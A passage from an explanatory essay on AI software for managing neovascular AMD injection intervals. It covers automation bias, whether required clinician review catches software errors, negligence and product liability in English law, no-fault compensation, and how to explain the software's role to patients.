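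The new version still defines automation bias and includes errors of both commission and omission. It focuses on urgent decisions, where a clinician has too little time to consider other information. Choosing an interval for the next injection is not urgent in that sense, but the clinician may have only a minute or two for each scan, and the guidance sets no minimum review time.

In Britain, the limits on nAMD software come mainly from each product's approval, which currently leaves the decision with a clinician. However, Hogg and colleagues found that the register of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency listed software certified to interpret close-up skin images autonomously. That software is in class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. Autonomous nAMD monitoring is therefore possible in principle, but a manufacturer would need evidence for that specific use.

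### Why required review may not catch errors

A rule can give clinicians the opportunity to override the software, but whether they notice that an override is needed depends on their skill, their time and how the advice affects them.

In the English study, the AI classified 15 active eyes as stable, and the clinics recognised four of them as active without seeing its output. A legally required reviewer who was equally skilled and uninfluenced by the AI would still miss 11. If the reviewer instead abandoned a third of their correct judgements after seeing "stable", as the ophthalmologists using ReVision appear to have done, they would miss about 12. Such a review would be better at stopping false alarms, since the clinics avoided 53 of the AI's 84.

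Giving the reviewer more information does not necessarily solve this. The FDA sensibly recommends that exempt software come with a plain description of its data, method and test results, and show when patient information is missing. But in the glaucoma experiment, explanations did not make the optometrists more accurate, and some made wrong advice more persuasive.

Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises an alternative proposed by Green, in which institutions would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate how it works in practice, instead of relying on individuals to catch its mistakes. A macular service would then have to publish an audit of the decisions clinicians make with the software,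 because a policy that a clinician reviews every scan would not be enough.

### How fear of blame could change decisions

A clinician can face a claim for following wrong AI advice or for overriding correct advice, and English law judges both by the same standard. Under the *Bolam* test, as Holm and colleagues describe it, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision. The later *Bolitho* case added that the court must be satisfied that this body's opinion has a logical basis. A clinician is therefore not liable merely because the decision was wrong, whether they followed the AI or overrode it.

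Jurors may still react differently to a doctor who mistakenly follows an AI than to one who mistakenly overrides it. In an American experiment published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

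A 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues tested the overriding of correct advice more directly. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and sided with the patient more often if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This suggests that a doctor who misses disease is in a weaker legal position if there is a record of the software finding it.

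In both experiments, people read short written cases and gave individual opinions, without hearing a trial or deliberating as a jury. Neither experiment concerned nAMD. The results also apply less directly to England, where judges normally decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

If clinicians expect this reaction, the safest policy for them is to shorten the interval whenever either they or the software call the eye active. The four-cell table shows what that policy would have meant in the English data:

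| Shorten the interval when | Intervals shortened | Active eyes missed | Stable eyes brought back early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic calls the eye active | 147 | 69 | 86 |
| The AI calls the eye active | 199 | 15 | 84 |
| Either calls the eye active | 258 | 11 | 139 |

Compared with following the AI alone, the defensive policy would have caught four more active eyes and brought back 55 more stable ones early. That trade-off may be right for a patient with one good eye. As a general policy, it could fill the clinic with unnecessary appointments and delay urgent ones. A patient who loses sight because of such a delay is unlikely to trace it to a cautious decision about another patient, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage the practice.

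A hospital could reduce this pressure by deciding in advance how staff should handle disagreements with the AI, and by defending those who follow the policy and record their reasons. It would also have to support clinicians whose reasonable overrides turn out badly. Otherwise they will learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them.

### Who should pay for the harm

The case for holding the clinician responsible is that they can examine the patient, inspect the scan and refuse the advice. They may also have information that the software lacks, and the possibility of a legal claim gives them a reason to check. This argument is strongest for obvious errors, such as when the software marks fluid outside the retina.

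Holding the clinician responsible works less well when the AI's error is hard to see. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her to use an AI that outperforms the average specialist. The AI puts the likelihood of one cause of a patient's chest pain at 76%, and the symptoms fit. She starts the recommended treatment, but the patient has a rarer condition that makes it dangerous. She could be negligent if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly, even though the hospital gave her little time and good reason to trust the advice.

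The idea that AI systems for recommending treatment are only ever advisory has been called a "legal fiction". This fiction can also leave patients worse off, because if following a very accurate system is reasonable, a patient harmed by one of its rare errors will struggle to prove that the doctor was negligent. Better software could therefore reduce the number of injuries while making it harder for each injured patient to get compensation.

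Manufacturer liability would place the cost on the company that can correct the software. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient must show that a defective product caused the harm, but need not prove negligence. Holm and colleagues identified several obstacles in 2021. A court may not treat software as a product, and the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. An error also does not prove a defect if similar systems make just as many.

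The type of error could therefore decide the case. If software repeatedly mistook large pigment epithelial detachments for intraretinal fluid, an injured patient could point to a systematic fault. The 81-year-old would have a harder time proving her claim, because her eye was exactly at the threshold and any threshold will misclassify some eyes.

Under no-fault compensation, a patient does not have to choose a defendant and can claim from a fund by showing that treatment had an unexpected and harmful outcome. New Zealand has had such a scheme for personal injury since 1974. From 1992 patients had to show medical error, but a reform in 2005 removed that requirement. Patients in the scheme cannot sue for damages. Holm and colleagues report that the reforms gave more people access to compensation and raised its cost.

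Sweden and Denmark also have no-fault schemes. Projected cost has been the most common obstacle where governments have considered such a scheme but not introduced it. Critics also argue that doctors and companies have less reason to be careful if nobody is at fault. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could recover money from manufacturers when faulty design caused the harm, which would preserve some of that incentive. Clinicians might also report mistakes more openly under a no-fault scheme, and clinics need those reports to audit their use of AI.

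Because nAMD can damage sight even when treatment is timely, a no-fault fund would still face the difficult task of deciding whether the 81-year-old's loss was unexpected and whether the extra two weeks contributed to it. But she would not have to prove why the software was wrong or that the clinician should have noticed. That is probably the best argument for such a scheme here, but whether it justifies the cost depends on how many patients would qualify.

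### What to tell patients

Article 14 and the American guidance concern what the clinician knows about the software, but don't set out what the clinician should tell the patient. Many patients in the surveys described earlier wanted a human to make the final decision, so they should at least know who makes that decision and what part the software plays.

The clinician could explain this to the 81-year-old in a few sentences: "Software measures the fluid on your scan, and I decide when you come back. Today it rated your eye as stable, but I think the disease may be returning. A colleague will look at the scans, and we'll ring you if the date changes." Telling her that a doctor checks everything would be misleading if the doctor usually just reads the software's label.

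A patient who asks how accurate the software is needs to know how often it makes the error that worries them. "In one study, about five of every 100 eyes the software labelled stable had active disease" is more useful than an overall accuracy of 81%, and the clinic's own figure, if it has one, is better still. Patients who would prefer a decision made without AI should also hear that clinicians working alone missed more active disease in that study.

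If a patient is harmed, the clinic should explain what the software reported, what the clinician thought before seeing it, and why the clinician followed or rejected it. Otherwise, the patient may not know whether to bring a claim against the hospital, the manufacturer or both. The clinic can give that explanation only if, at the time of the visit, it recorded the clinician's first judgement, the software's version and output, and the final decision.
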